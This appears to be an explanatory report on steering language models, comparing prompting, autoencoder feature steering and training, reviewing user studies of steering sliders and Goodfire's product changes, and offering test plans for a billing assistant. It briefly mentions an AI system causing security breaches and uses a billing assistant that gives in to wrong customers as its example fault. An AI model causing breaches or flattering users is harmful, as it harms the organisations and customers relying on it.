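Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while autoencoder features scored about equally poorly on both. Today's leading models are far better at following instructions than either of these models, so the gap between prompting and autoencoder features has probably widened. Every steering method got worse at following the request as the steering got stronger.

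The feature summaries were partly at fault. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's summaries tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, and a mislabelled feature will fail a test of whether it produces what its label describes.

In a May 2026 follow-up, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written summaries with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each tag, such as "baseball", they looked for a feature that was active on posts with that tag and on few others. They dropped features with little effect on the model's output, kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site, and chose a separate strength for each feature.

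With several of the sites, the selected features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, which had scored roughly 0.6 on it in the original benchmark. The features had also done better than randomly chosen ones when the researchers kept their old Neuronpedia summaries, so the gain came partly from picking better features, not only from naming them better. Prompting still did best. Jørgensen and Hansen call it a hard baseline to match because training taught the model to respond to prompts. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product but still interesting to researchers. They couldn't get feature steering to work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

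The new result shows that some features are good controls, but a panel can't assume that the one it needs is among them. The 50 features that best match a sports forum will include one for baseball, but probably none for whether a billing assistant gives in to customers.

The benchmark also rewards some behaviour that a company would consider a fault. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1.5 out of 2, because the aim was to get the concept into the reply. Companies more often want to remove a behaviour without changing anything else, which neither paper measured. Still, prompting came first in both papers, which is enough reason for the billing panel to try it first.

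### What people made of steering controls

Ease of use might be a reason to offer sliders even if instructions work better. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* (2025) describes a steering tool for laypeople built on a Llama model. Its designers thought existing tools overwhelmed people with too many features. After two phases of user research, they tested their own design during development and again at the end. The most valuable use they found was creating personas for particular purposes, so they simplified the controls and made it easy to compare responses. A layperson can judge a persona by reading a few replies, but checking whether it still gets the refund rules right needs a separate test.

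*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared three interfaces for steering a chatbot between opposite preferences, such as budget and luxury. When asked where to eat, the chatbot might suggest an affordable chain at one extreme and a Michelin-starred restaurant at the other. One interface had a slider, another set the preference through a calibration step, and the third learned it from the user. The 14 participants, from the US and Canada, also tried a chatbot they could steer only through prompts.

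Participants split six, five and three over which of the three steering designs they preferred. They also felt they had more control in their favourite interface, whether or not they did, so a favourable rating proves little, as with the MIT dashboard. These participants were also adjusting a chatbot to their own tastes, on which they are the authority, which is a different kind of decision from setting a slider for thousands of customers.

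The most detailed evidence about trust comes from specialists. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers for about 40 minutes each while they corrected errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with words. Seven of them had never used steering. The errors included calling a banana a zebra because of text added to the image, and mistaking a female doctor for a nurse.

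Participants first saw a ranked list of the internal components behind the wrong answer, with descriptions and example images, and then got sliders for changing those components. In the researchers' own illustration, switching off a component described as "woman" cut the score for "nurse" from 53% to 5% and raised the score for "doctor" from 42% to 85%.

All eight participants corrected both kinds of error. Before they had the sliders, two said they strongly trusted the explanations because the explanations seemed plausible and consistent. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Everyone used the sliders second, so some of this shift may have come from practice. Seven valued the example images, while four found the written descriptions confusing.

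Watching a model respond is a better reason for trust than a plausible description, but it is evidence about only one case. One participant corrected the zebra error on the fourth attempt without having noticed the added text or found the component responsible. Anyone who keeps moving sliders until the answer looks right has a fair chance of finding a setting that works for that example. Switching off "woman" might also make the model label female nurses as doctors, so a proper test would need to include pictures of female nurses.

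Three participants warned that correcting single examples doesn't show that a fix works generally, and three worried that changing one component would affect others. One suggested displaying an overall score so that people could weigh a local fix against its wider effects. For a billing assistant, the screen could show how many replies to unrelated questions got worse at the chosen setting.

Only one of the eight engineers understood that the slider multiplied a component's activity. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another thought it retrained the model. If engineers misread the slider this way, support staff will need a plain explanation next to it, including that returning it to neutral restores the original model.

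Labarta and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 190 people rated text steered towards six emotions at eight strengths. For five of the six emotions, they perceived stronger emotion as the steering increased, but past a certain strength the text became less coherent. Lay readers can therefore notice both an intended change of tone and a loss of quality. The experiment didn't test whether steering helped anyone make a better decision.

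### Goodfire's change of product

A company that builds a slider into its review process also depends on the slider's supplier. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a desktop interface for steering Llama that Goodfire released in 2024. Goodfire later sold access to steering through software, which it promoted as a substitute for much further training, though not for teaching a model new facts. A 2025 conference demonstration was more modest. According to AI Engineer, the speaker inspected and changed one particular failure to keep information confidential, and guarantees like those of conventional software were still a goal.

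In February 2026 Goodfire withdrew the demonstration interface and the software access. It gave no reason in its notice. The lay interface for creating personas had been built on that service.

The same month, Goodfire announced $150 million of new investment. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company describes a "model design environment" for a few selected partners and says it is putting more effort into training. It reports that it halved one language model's hallucinations by using information from inside the model to guide its training. Goodfire offers its current product, Silico, to companies that train or fine-tune models. *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as a tool for diagnosing faults as well as changing behaviour.

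Sliders may have failed in the market, but the company may equally have found that model builders pay more, or that an interface for a small, ageing Llama model wasn't worth maintaining. Interest in model internals hasn't faded. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Those talks suggest demand for diagnosis by specialists, but they are little evidence of whether support managers want controls of their own.

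### Which change to try first, and what to test again

| Situation | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rule has conditions or exceptions | Instructions | A sentence can state them |
| Harm is happening now | Restore the last good version, or change the instructions | Both are quicker than training |
| The model needs a new fact, such as a changed refund period | Put the fact in the instructions | Steering adds no knowledge |
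| A tested rule works but fades in long conversations, or users talk the model out of it | Further training | The behaviour no longer depends only on the prompt |
| The change is one of degree, such as length or formality | Instructions, then a slider if wording is too coarse | Reviewers can compare the results directly |
| The panel suspects that a hidden assumption affects replies | Steering, as an experiment | Changing the assumption can show whether it matters, as TalkTuner's controls did |

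For the billing assistant, the first row applies. The panel should write the rule, then test it on 20 customers who are wrong about refunds and 20 who are right. In an invented example, the assistant originally agrees with 9 of the wrong customers and all 20 of the right ones. It agrees with 2 of the wrong customers and 19 of the right ones under the new instruction, compared with 2 and 11 when the feature is turned down. A panel that tested only the customers who were wrong would rate the two changes equally good.

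After choosing, the company has to repeat different tests for each method.

| Change | Tests to repeat before release |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Every saved scenario, several times each; both sides of each exception; the rule in two or three wordings; a sample of unrelated conversations |
| Further training | New scenarios without the rule in the prompt; blind comparisons with the old model; the full safety tests; subjects and abilities that the training wasn't meant to affect |
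| Steering | The exact strength and combination of features planned for release; random pushes of the same size; other languages; repetitive text; knowledge and reasoning |

If the company later changes models, it will have to repeat some of this work. It can give the new model the same instruction and rerun the scenarios. It may have to repeat the training, because the earlier training changed only the old model's weights. It has to rebuild any steering control, because feature 9463 in one model's dictionary is unrelated to feature 9463 in another's.
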